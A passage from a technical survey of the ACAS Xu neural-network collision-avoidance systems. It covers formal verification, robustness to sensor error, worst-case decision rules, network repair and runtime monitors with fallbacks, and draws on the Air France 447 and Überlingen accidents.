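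The search also produced a partial proof. The rounded system was safe in all 3.7 million cases when the ownship's speed was limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and positions and speeds were rounded more finely. Checking those cases took about 32 minutes. Bak and Tran found another real collision when the ownship's speed was between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The proof does not cover the original networks, which could give different advice between the rounded states.

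These collisions are rare among random encounters. In batches of 1.5 million noise-free simulations at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per batch, mostly with a slow ownship and a fast intruder. When the aircraft were also converging vertically, they found only 0.07 per batch. In 150 million simulations at equal altitude, the fastest ownship to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision that simulation had missed, with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

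The earlier safety simulations by Julian and colleagues included sensor noise, so they could not distinguish near mid-air collisions caused by the noise from those caused by the network's own logic. Better sensors or a more robust network may prevent the collisions that Krish and colleagues found, but preventing those that occur without noise requires changing the advice itself.

### When simplified systems are provably safe

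Julian and Kochenderfer worked forwards instead. They divided the possible states into small cells and used ReluVal to find every advisory that the network could issue in each cell. They then assumed that the network might issue any of those advisories at any point in the cell, and marked every cell that the aircraft could reach a second later. They repeated this until the set of marked cells stopped changing. If the set never includes a near mid-air collision, the system is safe at all later times.

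If a cell contains a decision boundary, this method allows either advisory at every point in the cell, so a change of advice within it cannot invalidate the proof. But the method also includes paths that the real system could never follow, so the proof can fail even when no collision is possible.

For the vertical system, VCAS, the proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the ownship accelerates almost exactly as advised. It guarantees at least 390 feet of vertical separation when the two aircraft are at the same horizontal position. If the acceleration can differ from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared, the guaranteed separation falls to 101 feet, just outside the 100-foot limit, and at 6 feet per second squared the proof fails.

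For HCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer trained new versions of the networks that take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates instead of distance and bearing. If the aircraft fly at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, the intruder flies straight, and the turn rates are exact, the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The analysis covered 74.1 million cells and took 227 hours of processor time.

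Three changes broke the proofs:

| Change | What went wrong | Modification |
|---|---|---|
| Turn rates in HCAS vary slightly | The analysis reached a near mid-air collision | Lowering the cost of alerts and retraining restored the proof for variations of up to 0.2° per second, with more frequent alerts |
| A VCAS pilot may still be following an advisory up to 3 seconds old | The network kept reversing between climb and descend | A rule against a second reversal restored the proof |
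| HCAS position readings are off by up to 5% of the distance | Many cells allowed both strong left and strong right, whatever the previous advisory | Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising or limiting reversals |

Reversals can build up because pilots respond to advisories after a delay. If the intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent. But a pilot who is still following an earlier advisory to climb passes above the intruder, so the network advises a climb. By the time the pilot acts on the advice to descend, that advice is wrong too. The rule breaks this cycle by making the system keep its previous advisory instead of reversing a second time.

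The result for sensor error is the most relevant to robustness. A position error of 5 percent in each coordinate shifts the bearing by 3 to 4 degrees, about half the typical error of a TCAS antenna. With errors of this size, Julian and Kochenderfer could not rule out that the network would switch between strong left and strong right every second until the aircraft collided. They did not show such a collision, and their method may have included sequences of readings that no real encounter would produce. But the proof failed because small errors could change many single decisions, and because the analysis did not limit how those changes added up.

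### What the choice of verification method changes

Forward analysis can be much less conservative than this. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues tested two tools, NNV and nnenum, on ten encounters at equal altitude. In each one, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship starts somewhere in an area 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet deep. Both tools proved all ten encounters safe. Clavière and colleagues had earlier analyzed similar encounters by tracking a separate range for each variable, and could verify only 75 percent of the starting area when the intruder came from the side.

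The newer tools use star sets, which keep track of how the variables depend on each other. For example, the intruder's bearing shifts if the ownship starts further left, and separate ranges for position and bearing lose that connection. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also recorded which states led to which advisory. In their example with two possible advisories per step, this reduces the number of sets after ten steps from 781,250 to 512. nnenum took an average of 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took about 39 hours, mainly because the two tools divide the starting area and calculate the aircraft's motion differently.

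The tools disagreed about the advice in two encounters. In one, a faster intruder approached from directly behind, and the ownship's position differed by up to about 1,100 feet between the two versions of the simulation. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that small differences in the motion model or its numerical solution caused this. In this encounter, the ownship turns left or right depending on which side of the intruder's path it starts, so a tiny difference near that path can change which way it turns. Both tools still proved the encounter safe, since either turn avoided a collision.

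These proofs allow for uncertainty about where the ownship starts but not for sensor error, because the network in them receives the ownship's exact relative position at every decision. The ten encounters also have fixed speeds and headings, so the proofs do not conflict with the collisions that Bak and Tran found elsewhere.

### What this means for robustness

An encounter can be safe even if a tiny input error reverses the first turn, as long as the system then keeps to the new direction. Safe flight therefore doesn't require every single decision to be robust. Robust decisions also don't guarantee safety. The collisions Bak and Tran found happened with no sensor error, and a network could be locally robust at every state along such a path and still give the advice that leads to the collision.

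Every unsafe path that Krish and colleagues found needed repeated errors, and random errors would almost never line up to produce one. This is a good defense of the networks for aircraft with accurate satellite data or with errors that change quickly, but a much weaker one for aircraft that rely on antenna bearings, because those errors persist and are larger than the worst paths require. For these aircraft, a test of single decisions understates the risk if it treats the error in each reading as independent. A useful test would keep a realistic bearing error in place for the whole encounter and check whether the aircraft stay apart.

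The simplifying assumptions could matter as much as the noise. Krish and colleagues kept both aircraft at constant speeds, with the ownship at 800 feet per second. They list the intruder's speed as 5,000 feet per second, which is more than four times the networks' upper limit and probably a misprint, so it is unclear exactly which encounters the 0.63 percent applies to. Other speeds could make the minimum higher or lower. Julian and Kochenderfer could not verify HCAS when both aircraft flew at the same speed, partly because their method let the intruder get closer than it really could.

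Most of these studies also assume that the intruder flies straight. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, ran a million noise-free simulations for each of several kinds of encounter. With random speeds, headings and starting positions, about 8 in a million ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with about 410 to 600 when it held a constant turn. No advice can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that keeps turning towards the ownship, so any proof of safety needs some limit on what the intruder may do.

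The models of motion are simple too. In most of these studies, the aircraft start turning at the full rate immediately, while a real aircraft must first bank. Sheikhi and Bak provide a detailed F-16 model and propose further tests with position errors of 100 feet, turn rates that vary by 0.2 degrees per second and delays of up to a quarter of a second. Their experiments used the simple model without these errors, variations or delays, and they judged that full verification was still infeasible even with exact sensors and an intruder flying straight.

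Bak and Tran check for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so their proof for fast ownships could miss a collision between checks. They explain that enlarging the sets of states would extend the method to continuous time.

Each encounter involves only one intruder. With two, turning away from one may take the ownship towards the other, and the system has to combine the scores for both before it picks an advisory. A sensor error that would only delay a turn when there is one intruder could then change which intruder the ownship turns towards.

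## Making the decision itself tolerate input errors

Most tests of the ACAS Xu networks give them one reading and take the advisory with the best score, as if the reading were exact. A system can instead allow for the likely error when it chooses an advisory. Engineers can also train the network so that its scores vary less when the input changes slightly, or change its weights after a solver finds a mistake. These methods can reduce the harm from input errors, but they often produce more alerts or less accurate advice.

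### Averaging over the possible states

ACAS X already allows for error. Its tracking filter supplies several possible states, each with a weight, and the system averages each advisory's score over those weighted states. In this invented example, the filter supplies three states and the system chooses between two advisories.

| Intruder's path | Weight | "Clear of conflict" | "Weak left" |
|---|---|---|---|
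| Collision course | 0.25 | −60 | −8 |
| Passes 1,500 ft to the right | 0.50 | 0 | −5 |
| Passes 3,000 ft to the right | 0.25 | 0 | −5 |
| Weighted average | | −15 | −5.75 |

"Weak left" is the better advice on average, because an unnecessary turn loses 5 points and failing to make a necessary one loses 52. A system that relied only on the most likely state, the middle one, would advise "clear of conflict", which is better only if the probability of a collision course is below about 9 percent.

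A network can replace the table in this calculation if it runs once for each possible state. Averaging then also reduces the effect of the network's own mistakes. If the score for a state with a weight of 0.05 is wrong by 60 points, the average is wrong by only 3. Krish and colleagues gave the network a single reading at each step, so their figures for the smallest noise that causes a collision do not include this protection.

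The 2025 survey by Katz and colleagues calls this method QMDP and explains that it computes the table as if the state were known, then applies the weights only when choosing an action. Each score is therefore correct only if the system will know the true state from the next second on. If a bearing error persists, the system will not know the true state, so waiting looks safer than it is.

The weights can also be wrong. If a filter treats ten readings of a fixed bearing as independent, it will calculate that averaging has cut a typical error of 6.5 degrees to about 2.1. But averaging does not reduce an error that is the same in all ten readings, so the filter may give the true state almost no weight.

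### Choosing the best worst case

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that needs no weights, only a limit $\varepsilon_i$ on the error in each input. It finds the worst score that each advisory could have within those limits, and picks the advisory whose worst score is highest:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\min_{|s_i-\hat s_i|\le\varepsilon_i} Q(s,a)$$

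Here $\hat s$ is the measured state. If the three states in the example were the only possible ones, the worst scores would be −60 for "clear of conflict" and −8 for "weak left", so the system would turn. It would turn even if the collision course had a probability of one in a million.

Finding the exact minimum takes too long in flight, so Everett and colleagues calculate a lower bound. They replace each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative with two straight lines. Suppose that the possible errors let the input $z$ of a ReLU range from −1 to 3. Its output then lies between $0.75z$ and $0.75(z+1)$. Carrying such lines through all the layers gives a linear lower bound on each score, and the minimum of a linear function over a box has a simple formula:

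$$Q_l(\hat s,a)=\sum_i A_{a,i}\,\hat s_i+\Gamma_a-\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,|A_{a,i}|$$

The coefficient $A_{a,i}$ is the slope of the bound in input $i$, and $\Gamma_a$ combines the constants. Because each input has its own limit, the system can allow for a large error in bearing and a small one in distance. If an error in τ could select a different ACAS Xu network, the system could calculate bounds for every network that might apply and use the lowest.

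The same calculation gives an upper bound $Q_u$ on each score. Together they limit how much the chosen advisory can lose compared with the best one at the true state $s$:

$$\max_b Q(s,b)-Q(s,a^*)\;\le\;\max_b Q_u(\hat s,b)-Q_l(\hat s,a^*)$$

In the example, the limit is 0 − (−8) = 8 points. The actual loss is at most 5 points, because "weak left" scores −8 only in the state where "clear of conflict" would be disastrous.

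The straight lines make the bounds somewhat pessimistic. At $z=-1$ the lower line gives −0.75, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number, and the gap widens as the error limits grow. But when Everett and colleagues compared their bounds with tighter ones from a slower method, both led to the same action more than 99 percent of the time for error limits below 0.1.

### How the worst-case method performed

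Everett and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The robot travels at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of heading, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. Only its measurement of the other agent's position contains errors, which are either random or chosen to provoke the worst action. Each result is an average over 500 trials, 100 for each of five random seeds.

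With the ordinary network, the robot collided much more often as the errors grew. Raising the error limit that the robot assumed reduced collisions. The average reward also rose until the assumed limit reached about 0.1 metres, but dropped sharply above about 0.2. In one example with no measurement error, a robot that assumed a limit of 2 metres fled from the other agent and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the robot's detours, because the network's scores may be wrong when a detour takes the robot into situations unlike those in its training.

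The best limit for this robot does not apply to an aircraft. The robot scored 1 point for reaching its goal, 0 for failing to arrive, and −0.25 for a collision. Failing to arrive was therefore almost as bad as colliding, whereas an aircraft should accept many detours to avoid one collision.

The method also did well on two other control tasks. In one, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a point for every step, up to 200. Adversarial errors of 0.075 cut its average score from 200 to 105, and assuming errors of up to 0.1 brought it back to 200. In the other, the video game Pong, an adversary shifted the image of the ball by up to 7 pixels. The score was usually best when the assumed shift was close to the real one. When errors were random, the best limit in both the robot and pole tests was smaller than the largest possible error, because random errors are rarely the worst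 possible.

Computing time is unlikely to rule the method out. On a desktop processor, the method increased the robot's decision time from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds. At that speed, processing 30 intruders would take about 56 milliseconds. However, the robot's network had only two hidden layers, and aircraft computers may be much slower.

### Training the network to vary less

Instead of changing how the system chooses, engineers can try to make the network's scores less sensitive. Adversarial training looks for the perturbation $d$ that causes the largest error near each training point $x_i$, and adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce that error:

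$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{|d_j|\le\varepsilon_j} L\big(F_w(x_i+d),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $F_w$ gives the network's scores, $y_i$ is the target and $L$ measures the error. In their review of earlier work, Everett and colleagues explain that such defences did well in experiments but often failed against more sophisticated attacks, and that training a provably robust network for control was still hard. Those failures matter less here because sensor noise isn't chosen to exploit the network's weak points, as an attack is. A solver can also check the finished network.

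Choosing the target is harder for collision avoidance than for image recognition, because a small change in an encounter can change which advice is correct, whereas a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. If the network must give the scores for $x_i$ everywhere within the error limits, neighbouring grid points with different scores create conflicting targets, and the network can only approximate both. Using the table's interpolated score at $x_i+d$ as the target would avoid the conflict and make the network more accurate between grid points, but the network would still be as sensitive to input errors as the table.

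Training can also limit the network's slope by scaling down, after each step, any layer whose norm exceeds a set value. The ACAS Xu networks have seven layers of weights, so a limit of 1.2 per layer keeps the slope of the whole network below $1.2^7$, or about 3.6. As with AlexNet, this bound can be far above the true slope, so the network may end up flatter than intended.

A flatter network can put a boundary in the wrong place. Suppose that in the table, "weak left" scores 8 points higher than "clear of conflict" at bearings below 30 degrees and 2 points lower at bearings above 30. If the difference between the scores can change by only 0.5 per degree, going from +8 to −2 takes 20 degrees. The closest fit spreads this change evenly around the jump, from 20 to 40 degrees, so the difference reaches zero at 36 degrees and the network advises a turn for 6 degrees too long. If "weak left" instead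 scored 2 points higher below 30 degrees and 8 points lower above it, the difference would reach zero at 24 degrees, and the network would not advise a turn between 24 and 30 degrees, where the table does.

When a known penalty causes a jump, engineers can apply the penalty by formula after the network has run, as Julian and colleagues did for "clear of conflict". Limiting the slope may partly explain the low accuracy of Leino and Fredrikson's provably robust ACAS Xu network, but their experiment did not separate this effect from other causes.

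### Repairing a trained network

When a solver finds an input for which the network gives the wrong advice, engineers can add that input to the training data and retrain the network. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) warn in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* that this can reduce accuracy on other inputs.

Changing a single weight can do the same. Suppose the lead of "weak left" over "clear of conflict" is $0.4h-1$, where $h$ is the output of one ReLU. At the counterexample $h$ is 2, so the lead is −0.2 and the network wrongly fails to turn. Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the lead +0.2 and corrects the advice. It also moves the boundary from $h=2.5$ to $h=1.67$, so every other state with $h$ between those values now gets "weak left", including any where "clear of conflict" was right.

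Majd and colleagues try to limit this damage by adjusting only one layer. They use an optimiser to search for new weights that satisfy the requirement at a sample of inputs, while keeping the error on the original task and the change in the weights small. They tested this on a small network that rotates points by 45 degrees, using 200 samples to force its outputs into a permitted region. Repairing the first layer preserved more of the network's accuracy than repairing the last.

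Repairing an early layer is also much harder than repairing the last one, because the optimiser needs a yes-or-no variable for every later ReLU at every sample, while repairing the last layer needs no such variables. A public ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so repairing its first layer with 200 samples would need 60,000 variables.

The repair guarantees the requirement only at the sampled inputs, so a solver still has to check the inputs between them. It also has to repeat any earlier proofs, since they applied to the old weights. At the average speed Irfan and colleagues reported, checking every box for one of their networks would take one machine about 12 days. That is practical for an occasional repair but too slow for one made during a flight.

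### More alerts and larger manoeuvres

A system that allows for larger errors will make more unnecessary turns. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, warn that planning for the intruder's worst possible path can cause far too many alerts. Planning for the worst sensor error has a similar effect. Unnecessary manoeuvres can lead to a collision with a third aircraft, and pilots who receive too many alerts may stop following them.

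A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Everett and colleagues suggest setting the limit at twice the sensor's standard deviation, which is about 13 degrees for a TCAS antenna. At a range of 20,000 feet, a 13-degree bearing error shifts the intruder's apparent position about 4,500 feet to the side. If the relative velocity is known exactly, an intruder that appears likely to pass 5,000 feet away could actually pass within 500 feet. A system that plans for the worst case and acts at this range might therefore have to turn for intruders across a strip ten times as wide as the real danger zone.

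Waiting until the intruder is 5,000 feet away would narrow the strip to about three times the danger zone. But at a closing speed of 1,300 feet per second, that leaves less than four seconds, which is too little time for a turn to help much.

The worst-case rule can also choose an advisory that is not the best in any possible state. Suppose an intruder is either slightly left or slightly right of straight ahead. A turn towards it scores −60, a turn away scores −5, and "clear of conflict" scores −40 in both cases. The rule picks "clear of conflict" because either turn could score −60. If both positions are equally likely, a turn in either direction averages −32.5, so the weighted average favours turning.

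ACAS X uses a similar rule for encounters with several intruders. For each advisory, it calculates an average score against each intruder and keeps the lowest. It then picks the advisory whose lowest score is highest. In the survey's example, the system makes no manoeuvre when intruders are equally far away on both sides. That is reasonable when both intruders are there, but much less so when one intruder could be in either of two places.

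A collision avoidance system can make better use of uncertainty without issuing more alerts. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes early simulations in which ACAS X had 47 percent less collision risk than TCAS and issued 40 percent fewer alerts, although it issued 38 percent more during approaches to parallel runways. These results reflect the whole design, so they do not isolate the effect of the averaging. TCAS left a lot of room for improvement because about half of its recorded advisories in the United States came when aircraft were flying with a normal 500-foot vertical separation in visual conditions.

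### Faults that these methods cannot correct

The worst-case guarantee no longer applies if an error exceeds the assumed limit. With normally distributed errors and a limit of two standard deviations, this happens in about one reading in twenty for each input. If the errors are independent, the next reading will probably be within the limit again. But a persistent error could exceed the limit for a whole encounter, so one encounter in twenty could have no guarantee at all. Raising the limit to three standard deviations would make this much rarer, but it would also raise the antenna's limit to nearly 20 degrees and cause even more unnecessary turns.

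Allowing for sensor error also does not correct wrong scores. If the sensors are exact, the averaging and worst-case methods both choose the same advisory as the network alone, so the collisions that Bak and Tran found with perfect sensors would still happen. Everett and colleagues assume that the network has learned the correct scores. They suggest allowing for a training error of up to α by subtracting α from every advisory's lower bound, but this never changes the choice because all the bounds fall equally. Retraining or repairing the network might correct wrong scores, but only after someone finds the fault.

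None of these methods can help when the sensors have missed an intruder or when no good option is left. The limit on the loss only compares the chosen advisory with the others, so it can be close to zero just before a collision that no turn can prevent.

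## When handing control to another system is warranted

Averaging, worst-case choice and retraining all leave some bad advice in place. Designers can therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks the network in flight and switches control to a fallback, either another controller or a pilot, when the network is unreliable. This does not always reduce risk, because the fallback also makes mistakes and switching takes time that the aircraft may need for its turn.

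### Comparing two risks

Suppose the monitor raises a warning $w$ when the measured state is $\hat s$. Let $p_N$ be the probability of a near mid-air collision if the network keeps control, and $p_F$ the probability if the fallback were already in control in the same situation. Let $c$ be the risk that the change itself adds, for example by delaying a turn or reversing one that has begun. Handing over reduces the risk only if

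$$p_N(\hat s,w) \;>\; p_F(\hat s,w)+c(\hat s,w)$$

The left side is the risk of leaving the network in control, and the right side is the risk of replacing it. All three terms describe the situation after the warning, so the average safety records of the network and the fallback are not enough to decide whether to switch.

The state must also be recoverable, meaning the fallback can still avoid a collision from there. If it cannot, $p_F$ is close to 1 and the inequality normally fails. But a separate check is useful because engineers can often calculate which states are recoverable, while the probabilities are hard to estimate.

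The percentages in this table are hypothetical.

| Situation | Risk with network | Risk with fallback | Added by switching | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning often means a real fault | 2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | Hand over |
| The warning is nearly always a false alarm | 0.45% | 0.5% | 0.3% | Keep the network |
| Both systems use the same faulty sensor | 2% | 1.9% | 0.3% | Keep the network |
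| The collision is four seconds away | 40% | 35% | 10% | Keep the network |

Handing control to the fallback system cuts the risk from 2 to 0.8 percent when the warning often means a real fault. If the network and the fallback share a faulty sensor, the fallback is slightly better, but switching to it adds more risk than it removes.

### How often a warning means danger

A monitor could test the network's local robustness at every decision, and raise a warning whenever some input within the sensors' error would change the advice. Bayes' rule shows how little such a warning may mean. With $H$ for harmful advice and $W$ for a warning,

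$$P(H\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(W\mid H)\,P(H)+P(W\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 decisions are harmful, and that the monitor catches 9 of them but also gives a false alarm for 20 percent of the harmless decisions because they lie near a boundary. These numbers are hypothetical too, but the 20 percent is close to the 19.5 percent of points that Leino and Fredrikson could not certify for their ACAS Xu network. The monitor then gives 1,998 false alarms and 9 correct warnings, so only 0.45 percent of its warnings are correct.

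If the fallback and the switch together carry a risk of 0.8 percent, handing over at every warning would cause about 16 harmful outcomes to prevent 9. A less sensitive monitor would do better. If it caught only 7 of the 10 harmful decisions but gave false alarms for 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, it would raise about 57 warnings, and the probability of harm after each would be 12 percent. Handing over at all 57 would leave about 3.5 harmful outcomes per 10,000 decisions, compared with 10 without a monitor.

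A monitor based only on robustness cannot avoid these false alarms, because the advice has to change at some point in any encounter that needs a turn. The aircraft will rarely cross the whole sensitive zone around that change between one decision and the next. A distance tolerance of 0.018 on the network's scale makes the zone 2,170 feet wide, and two aircraft closing at 1,300 feet per second need more than one second to cross it. The monitor would therefore raise a warning in most encounters where the network correctly orders a turn.

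A more useful monitor would warn only when the readings fit some state in which the wrong advisory could be much worse than the right one. It could also warn when the aircraft enters a region where a solver has found that the network's output differs from its table.

### A fallback that is better only on average

A fallback can have a better overall record and still be the wrong choice after a warning. Suppose that the monitor flags 1 percent of encounters, and that the two systems have these hypothetical rates of near mid-air collision:

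| Encounters | Network, per 10,000 | Fallback, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (1%) | 40 | 60 |
| Not flagged (99%) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| All | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The fallback has half the network's overall risk, but handing over in the flagged encounters would raise their risk by half.

This could easily happen, because warnings come from unusual situations. For example, a simple fallback that always climbs would do worst in the level encounters where the ACAS X table waits. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, describe a delivery drone that lands when its vision system becomes unreliable, but may come down in trees or on a road. They criticise earlier designs for assuming that a safe fallback is always available.

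Engineers can use simulation to measure directly whether each handover helps. They pause the simulated encounter when the monitor raises a warning, then run it to the end twice, once with the network in control and once with the fallback, using the same intruder movements and sensor errors both times. The result still depends on how realistic the encounters and errors are.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

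A monitor that waits until the aircraft is about to break a safety limit will act too late. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If the brakes take a second to respond, an automatic braking system must act at least 105 metres from a wall.

The computer scientist Lui Sha addressed this problem with his Simplex architecture, which he described in a 2001 article. It combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and the simple one takes over before the machine leaves the region from which the simple one can recover it. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which summarises the article, gives neural networks as an example of what the complex controller may contain.

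For a machine that should settle at a target, such as a balanced pendulum, engineers can find this region with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that keeps falling while the simple controller is running. The states in which this quantity is below a chosen value form an ellipsoid, and a machine that starts inside it stays inside. Engineers look for the largest ellipsoid that fits within the machine's safety limits and switch to the simple controller at its edge.

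An aircraft avoiding another has no such resting point. Engineers could instead work backwards from every near mid-air collision, as Bak and Tran did, but with the fallback choosing the manoeuvres. The states that never lead to one form the recoverable set $\mathcal R$. The network may then issue advisory $a$ only if

$$h(s,a,u)\in\mathcal R \qquad\text{for every } s\in B(\hat s)\ \text{and every } u\in U$$

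Here $B(\hat s)$ contains all the true states that fit the readings, $U$ contains the movements the intruder might make, and $h$ gives the state at the moment the fallback could take over.

This test checks whether the simple controller could recover from the result of a command, so it doesn't need to determine whether the network's advice is correct. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, points out that correctness is often impossible to determine for a complex controller. The system can still safely carry out a doubtful command that passes the test, and it rejects any command that might lead outside the recoverable region. A network that alternates between advising left and right while the intruder is far away would therefore not trigger a handover.

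The test depends on assumptions about the intruder. If $U$ allows a faster intruder to keep turning towards the ownship, very few states may be recoverable. Large sensor errors also make the test stricter, since every state in $B(\hat s)$ has to pass. Because the rule lets the network continue until the last safe moment, the fallback has little margin for error when it takes over. Handing over earlier may be less risky if there is strong evidence of a fault.

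The time needed also depends on what the network has been doing. Suppose an aircraft flying at 700 feet per second must move 500 feet sideways by turning at 3 degrees per second. The monitor needs one second to detect a fault and another to switch control, and a pilot needs five more seconds to respond. The table shows how long before the collision the fault must begin to leave time to avoid it, and how far away the intruder is then if the aircraft are closing at 1,300 feet per second.

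| Who takes over | Network was flying straight | Network was turning the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fallback | 7.2 s (9,400 ft) | 10.0 s (13,000 ft) |
| Pilot | 12.2 s (15,900 ft) | 25.3 s (32,900 ft) |

An aircraft that is turning the wrong way loses more than 15 seconds from a five-second delay, because it must first undo the turn. These are minimum times and don't allow for errors in the intruder's position.

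Designers can also restrict what the network does before anything goes wrong. Sinha and colleagues adjust a robot's normal plan so that it can always reach a recovery set, a group of safe states in which the fallback can keep the robot indefinitely, within a fixed number of steps. For the drone, standing still on the ground in an open field would qualify. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its recovery set would need to contain states where the aircraft are moving apart and the intruder cannot catch up.

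### When both systems rely on the same sensor

A robustness monitor gives a warning when a sensor error could change the advice, but the fallback often reads the same sensor. Suppose the lookup table is the fallback. Two separate mistakes can lead to the wrong advisory:

$$N(\hat s)\ne T(\hat s) \qquad\text{or}\qquad T(\hat s)\ne T(s)$$

When the network and the lookup table choose differently for the measured state, switching to the table corrects the network's mistake. But if a bearing error puts the intruder on the wrong side, the table will also choose the wrong turn, because it uses the same measurement. Many inputs near a boundary between the network's choices are also near a boundary in the table, so a warning that an input is near the network's boundary is no reason to prefer the table.

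A small overlap in the causes of failure can make it much more likely that a network and its fallback both fail. If each fails independently in one encounter in 1,000, both fail in one encounter in a million. But if 1 percent of the network's failures come from a cause that also defeats the fallback, both fail in about 11 encounters in a million. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, makes the same point about running several versions of a program side by side.

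A second network trained on the same table would make a poor fallback because it would copy the table's mistakes and might fail at the same jump in bearing between 180 and −180 degrees. Developing more versions also leaves less effort for each one. In the model that Foo takes from Sha's article, a program's reliability is $e^{-C/E}$, where $C$ is its complexity and $E$ is the effort spent on it. If one program with the full effort is 90 percent reliable, each of three programs with a third of the effort is only 73 percent reliable. A majority vote among the three is right 82 percent of the time, even if their faults are independent. A fallback that is much simpler than the network needs far less effort to become reliable.

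Adding copies of the same sensor doesn't protect against a cause that affects every copy. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its three airspeed measurements dropped within a few seconds of each other. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three values and reject one that strays too far from the others, which protects against a single faulty probe but not against ice in all three.

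The fallback system needs to use different information or make a decision that doesn't depend on the faulty measurement. Sinha and colleagues allow their fallback to use only measurements that they assume remain accurate when the vision system fails. For a collision avoidance network that advises turns, the fallback might be a climb or descent. According to Katz and colleagues, the vertical ACAS X logic uses the time until horizontal separation is lost but not the intruder's bearing, so an intruder that appears on the wrong side would not by itself reverse the vertical advice. A bearing error could still distort the estimated time. Unmanned aircraft also often cannot climb or descend as fast as airliners.

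### The pilot as the fallback

When TCAS predicts the effect of an advisory, it assumes that the pilot will start to respond after five seconds. ACAS X instead models the delay with a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding in each second. If the average delay were five seconds, about one pilot in nine would still not have responded after ten.

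A pilot may need more time to take over from a failed network than to respond to a TCAS advisory. The advisory specifies the maneuver, but a pilot who takes over must first work out where the intruder is and which way to turn. The pilot of an unmanned aircraft is also on the ground and depends on a radio link.

On Air France 447, control returned to the crew with even less guidance. The autopilot disconnected about 35,000 feet above the Atlantic while the captain was resting, and the flight controls switched to a mode without protection against stalling. One of the two copilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, starting 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after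 the handover, killing all 228 people on board.

At first, the situation was easy to recover from. According to BEA's simulation, if nobody had touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The airspeed on the left display was correct again after 29 seconds, before the continuous stall warning began. BEA found that the copilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The screen that lists system failures showed no clear message that the airspeeds disagreed. A state can be recoverable for a well-prepared pilot but not for the one who takes over, so $p_F$ in the handover rule must describe what surprised crews actually do.

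Besides the accident, BEA studied 13 cases in which A330 or A340 aircraft lost reliable airspeed while cruising. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and every aircraft stayed within its safe range of speeds and angles. Apart from five deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. The accident therefore does not show that such handovers usually fail. These cases do not give a failure rate, because BEA chose them for the records they had left, and other crews may never have reported such events. The accident also does not show that the autopilot should have stayed on, since BEA warns that false airspeeds could make an autopilot move the control surfaces in ways that do not suit the aircraft's real speed.

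BEA found no sign that any crew on the 13 safe flights had followed the prescribed procedure, which suggests that crews often manage without it. But those aircraft were cruising, and their crews had time to hold a steady attitude until the readings recovered. A crew that takes over seconds before a collision would not have that time, so the 13 flights are weak evidence about collision avoidance.

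False alarms make people less reliable at taking over. BEA cites research in which operators ignored alarms that were rare, aggressive or unreliable, especially when they were busy. In a group of 17 similar events, many crews thought the stall warning did not fit the situation. A pilot who has seen a network's monitor give hundreds of false alarms may respond slowly to a real one.

In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed air traffic control instead of their TCAS advisory. The accident shows that adding an independent source of advice can create a new risk if nobody has settled which source takes priority. It did not involve a neural network or a faulty sensor, and it does not show how often pilots disregard TCAS.

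A fallback can create the same kind of conflict between aircraft. When both aircraft have TCAS or ACAS X, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Turn Left". The other then picks a compatible manoeuvre. If a fallback takes over after this exchange and reverses the turn, it may send both aircraft towards each other. The fallback must therefore receive these messages, and changing course in a way that contradicts them should count heavily in $c$.

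### Giving control back

Returning control to the network also carries a risk, which we can call $c'$. The fallback should keep control unless

$$p_N + c' \;<\; p_F$$

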